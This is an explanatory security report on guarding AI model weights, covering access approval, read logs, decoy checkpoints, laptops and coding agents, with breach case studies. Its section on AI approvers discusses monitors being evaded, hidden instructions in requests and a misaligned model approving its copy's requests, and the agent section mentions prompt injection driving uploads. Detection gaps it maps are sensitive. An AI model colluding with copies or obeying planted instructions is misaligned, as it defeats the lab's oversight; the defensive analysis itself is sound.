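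Approvers are more likely to approve requests by reflex as the number of requests grows, and short expiry times create more requests. Thirty researchers who renew their access every week generate 1,560 requests a year, or about 7,500 if they renew every working day. A lab that shortens the expiry time to improve security may therefore end up with approvers who barely read the requests. Moving routine work to interfaces that don't expose the files is a better way to reduce the load than lengthening every grant.

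**Emergency overrides** need a narrow definition. The Air Force allowed people to depart from its two-person rule when there was an immediate threat to someone's safety or a weapon's security, but not for war exercises. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense prohibits anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. Similarly, a lab's override could let an engineer stop a job or repair a failing storage system, but never send weights outside the network. A product deadline wouldn't qualify, and someone else should review every override the next day.

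**Service accounts** are harder to control because nobody can approve each read by a program that runs all night. If an evaluation tool can open every checkpoint in the lab, a researcher who can edit its script can make it open any of them without filing a request.

The second person therefore has to approve changes to the program's code and permissions. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. But Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that human review of its shared code covers only some research code, because it merges research code into the main codebase less consistently. Unreviewed changes are therefore most likely in research tools. A lab can limit the damage from such changes by giving each job its own account, which can read only the copies the job needs.

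**Copies made during an approved read** remain after access automatically expires. At 10 GB per second, a job could copy the 800 GB Heron fine-tune from the earlier example in 80 seconds, or 45 times in an hour of access. The approver should therefore see where a job will write as well as what it will read, and the storage system should block writes to any other destination.

The size of a write doesn't show whether it is legitimate, since an ordinary fine-tuning job also reads 800 GB and writes 800 GB. A matching hash would reveal an unmodified copy, but a suspicious file with a new hash may need the direct comparison of weights described earlier.

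### Whether an AI can be the second approver

An AI approver could read a job's whole script, check the request against the registry and answer within seconds at any hour. It wouldn't become less careful after a hundred requests. This would help reduce reflex approval and the delays that drive researchers to make unofficial copies.

In April 2026, Anthropic used a Claude model to check proposed code changes for security flaws and for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The same comparison would be useful for access requests, for example when someone asks to run a short evaluation but the script saves the full weights. But Anthropic's two-party control still requires a second employee, and the company doesn't let its Mythos Preview model manage access controls.

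The main worry is that a thief could learn how to deceive the AI and then do so every time. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of a different system, an AI monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour by AI agents. The monitor withstood about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies people devised to get past it, but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Access requests are shorter and simpler than the agents' work, so an AI might judge them more reliably. But the requester writes both the justification and the script, and could hide instructions to the AI in either.

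An approver's independence is harder to judge when AI agents also make requests. Two copies of the same model may share a weakness, and a misaligned model might deliberately approve a request from its copy, so a lab should count copies of a model as one party. The person who started an agent shouldn't approve its requests either, because a thief who takes over that person's account would control both the request and the approval.

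A safer arrangement lets the AI refuse a request or send it to the security team, but requires a person to approve any request the AI clears. If the AI passes 10% of bad requests and a human independently passes 50%, together they pass 5%. But if the human trusts the AI and passes 90% of the bad requests it clears, the figure rises to 9%, almost as high as with the AI alone. The approver could decide before seeing the AI's verdict to keep the two judgements more independent. An AI could reasonably approve routine requests by itself for copies at the lower protection levels, where a mistake does little harm.

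## Recording and reviewing reads of weights

A read log records who or what read a stored file, when, from where and how much of it, so it can reveal the theft of a file of any size. Copying a checkpoint doesn't change the original's contents, hash or modification time, so the scans that keep the registry up to date don't detect it. Approval records don't reveal the theft either, because they show who had permission but not what that person did with it. Network records show how much data left the building, but an adapter or a small model barely changes the total.

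### The email theft that a read log exposed

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email in Microsoft's cloud belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), from a panel of US officials and industry experts, the group had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A software flaw made tokens signed with that key work for government and business accounts too. Because the key was genuine, Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens, so an alarm for wrong passwords or failed logins would not have detected the intrusion.

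The State Department noticed because it recorded reads. It paid for a premium licence that logged every time a person or program accessed mail. Its security staff had used this log to work out which applications normally read mailboxes, and had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that raised an alert when the pattern changed. On 16 June the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The group still downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later recreated part of the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in this log.

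The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and at first dated the theft to 21 June, but logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that access began on 6 June. Commerce couldn't check this in detail itself, because Microsoft had never collected the premium log for its accounts and could only start doing so on 23 June. A lab that switches on read logging only after it suspects a theft will also lack a detailed record of earlier reads.

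Microsoft also lacked the records to find out how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses and, nine months later, still didn't know. In September 2023 it had publicly said that the key probably came from a file saved when a system crashed, but it never found a crash file containing the key. After a theft, a lab that doesn't log reads could likewise be unable to tell which copy the thief took or whether the thief could get in the same way again.

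The State Department's rule worked because the group's access didn't match the way applications normally read mail. A researcher who steals a checkpoint with the lab's usual evaluation tool might not trigger a rule like that.

### What a useful record contains

A good record lets a reviewer compare each read with what the lab approved. The invented example below is one server's record from a routine evaluation of the Heron fine-tune in the earlier registry entry. The fine-tune's 160 files total 800 GB, which is too much for one server with 640 GB of GPU memory, so two servers each load half.

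| Field | Entry | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Person or job | Job 90417, started by a named researcher | The scheduler's list of jobs and the project's list of members |
| Machine | Evaluation server 12 | The servers that the scheduler gave to this job |
| Time | 14:02:10 to 14:02:50 | The job's start and end |
| File hashes | 80 files of the Heron fine-tune | The registry entry |
| Bytes read | 400 GB | The registered size of those 80 files |
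| Destination | Memory of server 12 | The destinations that the approver saw |
| Approval reference | Request 5521, valid until 18:00 | The approved copy, action and period |

The whole run looks like this:

1. The researcher asks to evaluate the model, and a second employee approves request 5521.
2. The scheduler starts the job under an account that exists only for this job, and attaches the job and request numbers to everything the job asks the store for.
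3. The two servers fetch the files in pieces. With pieces of 16 MB, for example, the store logs 50,000 separate requests.
4. A program combines these requests into one record for each server.
5. The program adds up the two records. The total of 800 GB matches the model's registered size, and the job's only output is a small file of test scores, so nobody needs to look further.

If one server crashes and loads its half of the weights again, the total read rises to 1.2 TB. The scheduler's record of the restart accounts for the extra 400 GB. Without that record, the difference would be a reason to call the researcher.

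Cloud storage logs can hold most of this information. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, a request can carry up to four extra entries, such as a job name, a ticket number or a justification, which appear in the log. Because the requester writes these entries, a thief can put anything in them, so the lab has to check them against its own approval system. The lab also has to look up the file's hash in the registry if the log identifies the file only by name.

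The destination is the hardest field to fill in. A store can record which machine received the data, but usually not what the machine did with it next. Copies within the same cloud are easier to follow, since Google's log of such a copy also includes the name of the receiving bucket. For anything else, the reviewer needs the machine's write records and the network records.

### Cloud read logs are off by default

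AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure can all record reads of stored files, but a customer has to switch this on. AWS's *Logging data events* classes these reads as "data events", which its logging service, CloudTrail, doesn't record by default. Google Cloud also leaves this logging off by default for every service except parts of its BigQuery database, according to *Enable Data Access audit logs*. Azure generates the log entries automatically but, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*, doesn't collect or store them until the customer creates a setting that specifies where to send them.

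| Service | Log that records reads | On by default? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail data events | No | $0.10 per 100,000 events, plus storage |
| AWS | Server access logs | No | Storage only, for delivery to a bucket |
| Google Cloud | Data Access audit logs | No | $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 GiB per project each month |
| Azure | StorageRead logs | No | Exporting them costs extra |

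Logging reads costs little compared with the value of the weights. AWS's published rate is $1 per million logged requests. Logging the 50,000 requests from one load of the Heron fine-tune would cost five cents. A lab that loaded it 1,000 times a day would pay about $1,500 a month, plus storage. Google Cloud charges by log volume, so logging the same activity there would cost about $1,400 a month if each entry took up 2 KB, a size assumed here for illustration.

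AWS's free alternative, server access logs, has serious weaknesses for this purpose. AWS delivers them on a "best-effort" basis, so an entry may never arrive. They also lack details of the login session, including the role the user had taken on, and AWS recommends getting those details from CloudTrail. A lab could keep both logs and use the free one to cross-check the paid one.

Switching on read logs one bucket at a time risks missing research copies. AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log reads in every bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data. A lab might do this for its production weights but forget the bucket that a researcher created last week for a merge experiment. Google Cloud has a safer option, an organisation-wide setting that covers all current and future projects and that no project can switch off. But a project can still exempt particular accounts from logging.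 An administrator could exempt an account and use it to read a checkpoint unseen, so the lab should set up an alert for any new exemption.

The lab should also test that log entries arrive. Azure customers have to choose each category of log for each resource. In one case on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, reads and writes appeared in a customer's logs but deletions never did, apparently because the platform wasn't producing those entries.

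### Reads that the log misses

The largest gap in recording reads is in shared file systems, which many clusters use because they are fast. Linux can store the time someone last opened a file, but not who opened it, and by default it updates that time at most about once a day if the file hasn't changed. Administrators often turn this feature off to reduce the load on disks. Auditing software can log the user's name each time someone opens a file. But many programs that load models then map the file into memory, and the log doesn't show how much of it they read.

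The name recorded for a read may also be wrong. In a common configuration, the file server accepts whatever user number the requesting machine sends, so someone with administrator rights on one machine can read files under a colleague's user number. The simplest remedy is to keep highly sensitive copies in object stores, which can log each request, and to use shared file systems only for less valuable copies.

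Shared service accounts can hide who started a read. If 40 researchers run evaluations through one account, the log may show that the evaluation tool read a checkpoint at 3 a.m. but not who ran it. Giving each job its own account, as in the example above, lets reviewers trace the read to a person.

The store's log doesn't record copies made from a cache or from memory. If a server keeps the Heron fine-tune on its own disk so that the next job starts faster, the store logs one read but no later copies from that disk. Deleting the cache when the job ends prevents this, but a program with administrator rights could still copy the weights from memory while the job is running. For such copies, a read log can at best show which machines held the model at the time, which narrows an investigation.

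Partial reads are easy to overlook because each one is small. A researcher who opened a different one of Heron's 5 GB files every working day would have all 160 after 32 weeks, without ever triggering an alert for reads above 50 GB. The lab therefore needs running totals for each person and each model over several months.

Those totals should count distinct parts of the model as well as bytes, because someone who reads the same 5 GB file 160 times has transferred 800 GB but holds only one file. Several people, or one thief with several accounts, could also split the files among them, so the lab should look for accounts whose partial reads together cover a model. Most evaluation jobs load the complete model, so a long series of partial reads is itself unusual. For adapters, the reader's identity is a better basis for an alert than the amount read, because a single 2 GB read can take the whole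 file.

Cloud logs also have smaller gaps. Google's audit log doesn't track reads of public files, so if someone accidentally made a checkpoint public, strangers could download it without appearing in the log. Google also removes the user's email and network address from the entries for some browser downloads. For both cases, Google suggests a separate usage log.

### A million reads a day

A log is useful only if someone notices the bad read among all the ordinary ones. As an illustration, suppose that a lab records one million reads a day, after combining requests, and that an automatic detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

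1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alerts a day

If a detector raised 1,000 alerts a day and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If one real theft happened in a year and the detector caught it, the correct alert would be one of about 365,000, and staff would probably have stopped reading the alerts long before it appeared.

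Most of those reads come from scheduled jobs that do the same thing every day. Suppose these account for 999,000 reads and people make the remaining 1,000. If the lab runs the detector only on reads by people, it gets one false alert a day:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

One alert a day is few enough to investigate properly. The real number would probably be higher, because people behave less predictably than scheduled jobs. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of people's reads, it would raise 20 false alerts a day, which one person could still check in an afternoon.

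However, the detector no longer examines 99.9% of reads, which a thief could exploit by editing an evaluation script, taking over a backup program's account or adding a new job to the schedule. AI agents make the division harder because they can launch jobs that look scheduled but that no person has reviewed. Reads by an agent should therefore go into the same group as people's unless the agent is running an approved script. That could make the group much larger. If agents made 100,000 reads a day, the 0.1% rate would produce another 100 false alerts a day.

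Scheduled jobs need a separate check, which can be stricter than a statistical detector. Each job declares in advance which files it will read, on which machines and how often, and a program flags any difference. If one read in 10,000 departs from its job's declaration for an innocent reason, such as a restart, the 999,000 daily reads still produce about 100 alerts. Grouping the alerts by cause helps, because one server that crashes and reloads 80 files can produce 80 of them.

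This check would catch an evaluation job that opened a model it had never used before, but not a job that read only the files it had declared and then sent them somewhere else. To catch that, the lab has to compare the job's reads with its writes and with the data leaving the network.

### Keeping the log honest

An insider who can read the weights may also be able to edit the log. Hash chains make such edits visible. The logging system computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

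Hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

If someone deletes or changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing those hashes. The lab can prevent this by sending the latest hash to a separate system, for example every ten minutes. An edited chain then won't match the stored hash. If someone cuts the last few entries, the shortened chain won't match either, though it would otherwise look valid.

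Write-once storage goes further by preventing anyone from changing or deleting an entry until a set date. It is most useful with a hash chain, which shows whether anything is missing. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, customers can check CloudTrail's log files with a digital signature or hash, but AWS offers no such check for server access logs.

Different people should run the weight store and the log, so that an administrator of the store can't erase the record of their own reads and an administrator of the log can't open the weights. To steal the weights and erase the record, a thief would need to recruit or impersonate both. The separation fails if one senior account can grant itself both roles, as the owner of a cloud organisation often can, so using that account should require two people.

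None of these measures helps with a read that the system never recorded. Someone could switch off the log, take the file and switch the log back on. Google Cloud records administrative changes in a log that customers can't disable, so turning off read logging there should leave a trace. The lab can also have a program read a harmless test file every few minutes and raise an alert if the read doesn't appear in the log.

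Logs also arrive with a delay. CloudTrail delivers data events about every five minutes, and server access logs take up to a few hours. As calculated earlier, a job could copy the Heron fine-tune in 80 seconds, so the alert will usually come after the copy exists. An egress limit gives staff time to act on the alert before the copy leaves the network. At 10 megabits per second, moving 800 GB out would take more than a week.

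### How long to keep the log

A lab may learn of a theft long after it happened, when a stolen model appears online or a former employee confesses. By then, logs kept for only a short time will have been deleted. In the 2023 case, Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because the logs went back only 30 days. A search for partial reads would also fail with a 30-day log, which would show at most 22 of the 160 files in the example above.

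For systems that hold signing keys, the Board recommends keeping logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more. For ordinary customer data in the cloud, it recommends a default of at least six months. Model weights are more like signing keys than ordinary data, since one unnoticed copy can do lasting harm. A sensible rule would be to keep a copy's read log for at least two years after the lab deletes the copy, and longer for its strongest models.

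Storage is a weak reason to keep less log data. At 2 KB each, records of the 50 million daily requests in the pricing example would take up 36.5 TB a year before compression, which is less than three full training checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model.

The log needs protection because it shows where the strongest models are and when staff use them. On Google Cloud, the ordinary role for viewing logs doesn't give access to logs of reads. But if the lab moves or copies these logs to its own storage, for example to keep them long term, anyone who can read logs there can see them. The lab therefore has to set the permissions again.

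### Decoy checkpoints

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that nobody has a reason to open. A lab could fill one with random numbers in the standard format for weights, give it a name such as "heron-final-helpful-only" and place it beside real checkpoints. Any read of it is worth investigating, so decoys avoid most false alarms. The theft of a decoy also does no harm.

A few programs, including backup tools and the scanner that looks for unregistered copies, will open decoys for ordinary reasons. The lab can exempt those programs by name, though a thief who takes over one of them would be exempt too. An AI agent might also open a decoy while exploring a folder. The resulting alert is still useful because it shows that the agent can reach files it doesn't need.

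Decoys work best against someone who is searching. If a folder holds 50 checkpoints and five are decoys, a thief who opens five at random has a 42% chance of opening at least one decoy. Opening ten raises the chance to 69%, and copying the whole folder makes it certain that the thief will touch a decoy. A researcher who already knows which checkpoint is best will open only that file. The registry can also reveal which checkpoints are decoys, so their entries should look normal to everyone except the few people who handle the alerts.

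A convincing decoy of a large model takes up terabytes, and a small file with an impressive name may look suspicious. Decoy adapters take up only about 2 GB each, and they help protect real adapters, which egress limits protect least.

### What labs have published

In its May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said it collects security events in a central log, analyses them automatically and raises alerts for suspicious activity. It called monitoring access to the weights a key task. The company also uses honeypots, or decoys, but doesn't say whether any of them imitate checkpoints.

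The account leaves out most of what an assessor would need, including what each record contains, how long the company keeps it, how many alerts staff receive, and whether the monitoring covers a fine-tune on a research cluster as closely as the production weights. OpenAI's August 2026 account of its new research environments mentions that the company had begun to improve its security logs.

The SL5 draft standard doesn't yet fill this gap. NIST's catalogue has a family of controls for audit logs, but version 0.1 of the draft has no section on them, probably because logging takes less time to set up than the measures the draft covers. Thiergart and colleagues note, however, that SL5 will need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

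A lab that logs every read of every research copy could announce that without helping anyone steal one. Labs do have good reason to keep some details secret. A thief could use a published alert threshold to decide how much to take each day, and a published retention period to decide how long to wait.

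## Keeping weights off laptops, notebooks and development machines

When a researcher copies a checkpoint to a laptop, the central store logs the read but not what happens to the file afterwards. The researcher then takes the laptop home, connects it to other networks and backs it up separately. A thief can steal any weights stored on the laptop. Even if it holds none, a thief can use saved credentials, such as a cloud access key or an open login session, to read the central store.

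### Why file size decides which risk matters

The table applies the file sizes calculated earlier to a laptop with a 1 TB disk and 64 GB of memory. The first three rows are for a model of one trillion parameters.

| Copy | Size | On the laptop | Main risk from the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | Doesn't fit | Credentials |
| 16-bit weights | 2 TB | Doesn't fit | Credentials |
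| 4-bit weights | 0.5 TB | Fits on the disk, but not in memory | Mostly credentials |
| Distilled model with 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | Fits and runs | Both |
| Adapter | 2 GB | Fits, but needs its base model | Both |

Saved credentials endanger every copy they can open, whatever its size, and for the largest copies they are almost the only risk. A thief who finds a working key can use it from a rented server, where downloading the 0.5 TB file over a 1 gigabit per second connection would take about 67 minutes. The network source policies described earlier should reject that request, but they don't help if the thief controls the laptop and sends the request from there.

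Development machines in the cloud face both risks even for large models, because a single large GPU server can run the 4-bit version.

### How weights end up on these machines

In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave no numbers for the weights still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and didn't name the labs involved. Thiergart also estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were well behind. RAND's SL2 rules out copies on those machines, so a lab that still had them hadn't finished SL2. The talk is now 18 months old, so someone assessing a lab should ask for the results of a recent scan.

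Debugging is an obvious reason to download a model, since stepping through code is easier on a local machine and a small model loads in seconds. But small models aren't always harmless. An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from the lab's strongest one starts at the highest protection level under the rule proposed earlier.

Other copies end up on machines without anyone deciding to keep them. Libraries that load models usually save each download in a hidden cache folder and leave it there. Hugging Face's library also keeps its login token in that folder by default, so someone who copies the folder may get both weights and a credential. Anthropic mentioned in 2025 that some of its code repositories contain model weights, so a developer who copies such a repository to a laptop may copy the weights too.

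A notebook is a document that combines code with its results. The researcher works in a browser while a notebook server runs the code on another machine, often one with access to checkpoints. Many notebook servers have a download button, so a researcher who is allowed to read a checkpoint on the cluster may also be able to copy it to a laptop. Notebooks also save whatever the code prints. If a researcher prints an access key while debugging, everyone who receives the notebook also receives the key.

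File synchronisation and backups multiply these copies. A sync program may upload everything in the documents folder to a cloud account and then download it to the researcher's home computer. If the laptop also backs up to an external drive, one download has produced four copies, and deleting the laptop's copy may not remove all the others.

Setting up a cloud machine with GPUs takes time, so a researcher may keep the same one for a year, with old checkpoints on its disk and saved keys that still work. Deleting the machine doesn't always delete its disks or their snapshots (saved images of a disk), so the weights can remain after the machine is gone.

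### How a Google engineer took documents with a work laptop

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used a company laptop to take confidential documents about the computers that train Google's AI models. No one accused him of taking weights. He had permission to read the documents because he developed software for the data centres that house these computers.

According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files, about three a day on average.

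Google had many of the usual defences. It identified each device before letting it onto the network, required two-factor login and logged employees' file transfers. It also had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving a network. The indictment alleges that passing the material through Apple Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection.

Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account in December 2023, while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all non-public information from his job. He didn't mention the earlier uploads.

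Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first made 19 months earlier. Security camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The files were still in the first personal account when the FBI searched it in January 2024.

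According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at the trial showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had therefore already signed the statement when he downloaded them.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge upheld the verdict on trade secret theft but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's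 government.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

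Pasting into a note-taking program is a poor guide to weight theft, because a 2 TB model is too large to paste. A 2 GB adapter, however, would upload in less than three minutes at 100 megabits per second, and putting it in an encrypted archive would hide its format from a filter.

Google's records were good enough to reconstruct a year of Ding's uploads, but Google didn't find those uploads until three weeks after it first questioned him, and only after it learned about the start-up. A lab that catches someone copying one file should search that person's whole history the same day.

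### How attackers reached LastPass's backups through a home computer

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores a user's passwords in an encrypted vault. In 2022 attackers stole data about its customers in two stages. They first took source code and technical information through the work laptop of an employee in Europe, according to The Record. They then used that information before LastPass had finished resetting its systems, SecurityWeek reports.

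The attackers still needed keys to read LastPass's cloud backups. The company had believed these were safe because it stored them elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Fines LastPass £1.2m After 2022 Breach*. Only four engineers had access to them, and the attackers chose one. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* summarises the UK data protection regulator's account of what happened next:

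1. The attackers broke into the engineer's personal device through a known flaw in third-party streaming software.
2. They installed a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and captured the engineer's master password.
3. They got past multi-factor login with a trusted-device cookie, a small file that tells a website it has already checked this device.
4. The engineer's personal and business vaults shared one master password, so the attackers could open both.
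5. The business vault contained an access key for Amazon's cloud and a decryption key. Together with the information from the first theft, these let the attackers extract a backup database of customers' personal data.

According to MakeUseOf, the second stage lasted from 12 August to 26 October 2022, and LastPass noticed it through alerts from Amazon's threat detection service. It affected up to 1.6 million people in the UK. The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined the company's British subsidiary £1,228,283 for breaking two provisions of data protection law (*Penalty Notice*, 2025).

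Unlike Ding, the engineer did nothing malicious, and the stolen database was never on the home computer. Attackers could steal a lab's weights in the same way if the lab encrypts its checkpoint backups well but lets four administrators keep the keys in vaults they open at home. Because only four people had access, the attackers also knew whom to target, which is the drawback of short access lists described earlier.

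LastPass afterwards helped to secure the engineer's home network, according to The Stack. That is worth doing, but refusing work logins from home computers is safer, because the lab's security then doesn't depend on whether an employee's family updates its streaming software.

### What each control stops

Anthropic's 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections includes the first four controls in the table. The other three are common in companies that handle sensitive data. The last column is a judgement based partly on the two cases above.

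| Control | What it mainly stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managed devices, which the company configures and can lock | Work logins from home computers, missing updates, unencrypted disks | An employee misuses a company laptop, as Ding did |
| Approved-software lists | Unknown programs, including simple malware | An approved program runs a harmful script |
| Hardware keys for login | Phishing and stolen passwords | A thief takes over a session after login |
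| Short sessions | Use of a stolen session days later | Malware waits for the next login |
| Remote desktops that hold no files | Copies of weights on the laptop | An intruder who controls the laptop also controls the remote session |
| Scans for weight files | Forgotten downloads and caches | Encrypted archives and personal devices escape the scan |
| Blocked removable storage | Fast copying to an external drive | The user uploads the file instead |

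Approved-software lists protect researchers less than most other staff. Anthropic says its list, together with software that watches for suspicious activity on each device, blocks "less sophisticated malware". These controls would probably have blocked the keylogger used in the LastPass breach if the engineer had been using a managed laptop. But a researcher's laptop has to allow Python, and Python will run any script. The list also wouldn't have stopped Ding from using Apple Notes, because the app comes with every MacBook.

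Hardware keys and short sessions work best together, but even a short session leaves plenty of time to steal a small file. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could download the 16 GB model in about two minutes. In an hour, they could download 450 GB, which is most of a 4-bit trillion-parameter model. Anthropic also uses "context-aware" access controls, which check circumstances such as the device and location as well as the user's identity. A lab can use these to reject a valid session that appears on a different machine.

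A remote desktop sends the laptop a picture of a screen while the files and programs stay in the data centre. The lab has to switch off file transfer and the shared clipboard, or the user can copy material to the laptop. This setup would have blocked the method Ding used, although he could still have photographed the documents. Photographs are useless for stealing a model, so remote desktops protect weights better than they protect ideas. They are less pleasant to use because every keystroke has to travel to the data centre and back.

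Blocking removable storage matters even for models too large for a laptop's disk, because the laptop can pass data straight from the central store to an external drive. Copying a 2 TB model to a fast drive at 1 GB per second would take about 33 minutes, if the network could supply the data that quickly.

Every control in the table leaves a gap for someone who has fully taken over a researcher's laptop. The best protection is to keep weight files, and credentials that can read them, off the laptop. If a researcher's everyday login can send prompts to a model and start approved jobs but can't read weight files, an intruder who takes over the session can't read them directly either. The rare tasks that need the files can use a separate login on a separate machine. Laptops shouldn't hold long-lived cloud keys, because the lab can issue a temporary one for each task.

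### Coding agents that use a researcher's credentials

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and reads the results. When a researcher starts one in an ordinary terminal window, it can usually open the same files and use the same saved logins as the researcher. It may then cause trouble without any bad intent:

- It may download a checkpoint to reproduce a bug, then finish the task and leave the file in a cache.
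- It may read a settings file that contains an access key, and so send the key to the company that runs the agent's model.
- It may follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or an outside code repository, for example to upload the contents of a folder.

The usual controls work less well when researchers run AI agents on their machines. An approved-software list doesn't stop an agent from writing a new Python script and running it. A hardware key that requires a touch stops an agent from starting a new login, but not from using a session the researcher has already opened. Asking the researcher to approve each command works for a while, but someone running three agents that each issue 200 commands a day would have to read 600 commands a day.

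Logs of who read a checkpoint are also less useful when an agent opens it with a researcher's credentials, because they record the access under the researcher's name. An investigator then can't tell whether the researcher chose to open the checkpoint or the agent opened it by mistake.

A lab can avoid much of this by giving each agent separate access grants, as described earlier, and running it in its own container or virtual machine. This separate environment contains the project's code but not the researcher's home folder, browser or saved keys. The agent's account can submit jobs to the cluster and read test scores, but can't open weight files. Its network connection reaches only approved addresses, which limits where hidden instructions could make it send data. If the agent needs a checkpoint, it files a request under its own name, and a person approves or denies it.

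This makes agents slightly less convenient, because they can no longer fix problems elsewhere on the laptop. The first time an agent can't find a file, researchers may be tempted to share their whole home folder with its environment. The lab should therefore supply an environment with the common tools already installed, and block sharing of the home folder.

### A procedure for using a model locally

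Researchers sometimes have a good reason to run a model on a laptop, such as testing code on a long flight. The proposed procedure below uses the four protection levels suggested earlier.

1. **Choose an open or low-level model.** To check whether a program loads data correctly, a researcher rarely needs a good model. The 275-million-parameter Olmicro takes up about 550 MB at 16 bits and is already public. A model filled with random numbers also works if the code needs the lab's own architecture, provided the architecture isn't itself a secret.
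2. **Get approval.** Open models need none. For a low-level model, the system can approve a request automatically if it names the copy, the managed laptop and the reason. Sensitive models need a decision by the security team, and highly sensitive ones stay in the central store.
3. **Encrypt the copy.** Full-disk encryption protects a lost laptop that is switched off, but malware can read the files while the owner is logged in. The model should therefore go into a separate encrypted folder that the researcher opens only when needed. The laptop's sync and backup programs should skip this folder.
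4. **Set an expiry date.** Two weeks is enough for most debugging. The copy gets its own location in the registry, and on the expiry date the lab's key service stops supplying the key to the folder.
5. **Confirm deletion.** A program on the laptop deletes the folder and then searches caches, the recycle bin and other folders for files with the same hashes. The registry entry closes only after the search finds nothing.

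Ding's case shows why the last step shouldn't depend on a signature. A search by the laptop's management software is better evidence, though it can't check personal devices or detect altered copies. Disabling the key protects encrypted copies that reached a backup by mistake, but not anything the researcher moved out of the folder. If the laptop hasn't reported the results of its search within a few days of the expiry date, the lab can block its access to other systems until it does.

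The procedure also works for cloud development machines, except that the lab can give the whole machine an expiry date and delete its disks and snapshots when it expires, so that researchers regularly start from a clean copy.

### Why researchers skip the procedure

A researcher who expects to find a bug in 20 minutes won't willingly wait two days for permission to look for it. The approved alternatives can also be frustrating. A remote desktop may lag on hotel internet, the shared GPUs may have a queue while the laptop sits idle, and some debugging tools work only on the local machine. Once the weights are on a laptop, the researcher can easily forget to delete them, because deleting them only frees disk space.

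Many people will judge, often correctly, that their file is harmless, but they are less able to judge whether its folder also holds a cloud key.

As with access requests, the best remedy is to make the approved route faster than the shortcut. A lab can keep an internal library of open models and test models filled with random numbers. Anyone can download a copy with one command, and it comes already encrypted and set to expire. The lab can also reserve a few GPUs for debugging sessions of less than an hour, which removes one reason to work locally.

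Scans can show how often people skip the procedure. Suppose scans find 40 low-level models on managed laptops, but the registry lists only ten of them. The other 30 were copied without going through the procedure. The lab should ask the people responsible what happened before it tightens the rules, because the remedy depends on the cause. People who gave up waiting need faster approval, while people who didn't know that a library had cached a model need a cache that empties automatically.

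## Controlling copies held by partners, contractors and cloud providers

A lab can lock its own laptops and scan its own disks, but it usually can't do either at another company. Research copies still end up outside the lab, because labs rent data centres, give early versions to customers and ask outside experts to test unreleased models. How much control the lab keeps depends mostly on whether the partner holds the files, runs them on its own machines for the lab, or only sends queries to the model.

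### What the lab can enforce in each arrangement

An API key, in the last row, is a password that lets a program send requests to a model.

| Arrangement | Example | What the lab can enforce | What it can't enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner holds the files | A customer installs an early version on its own servers | Which copy it sends, how it marks that copy, and a contract | Expiry, deletion, access lists or read logs |
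| The partner's machines run the files | A cloud company's data centre trains or serves the model | Encryption keys, job permissions and logs in the lab's own account | Who can physically reach the machines |
| The partner only sends queries | A testing company gets an API key | Logging, filters, rate limits and immediate cancellation | What the partner does with the answers |

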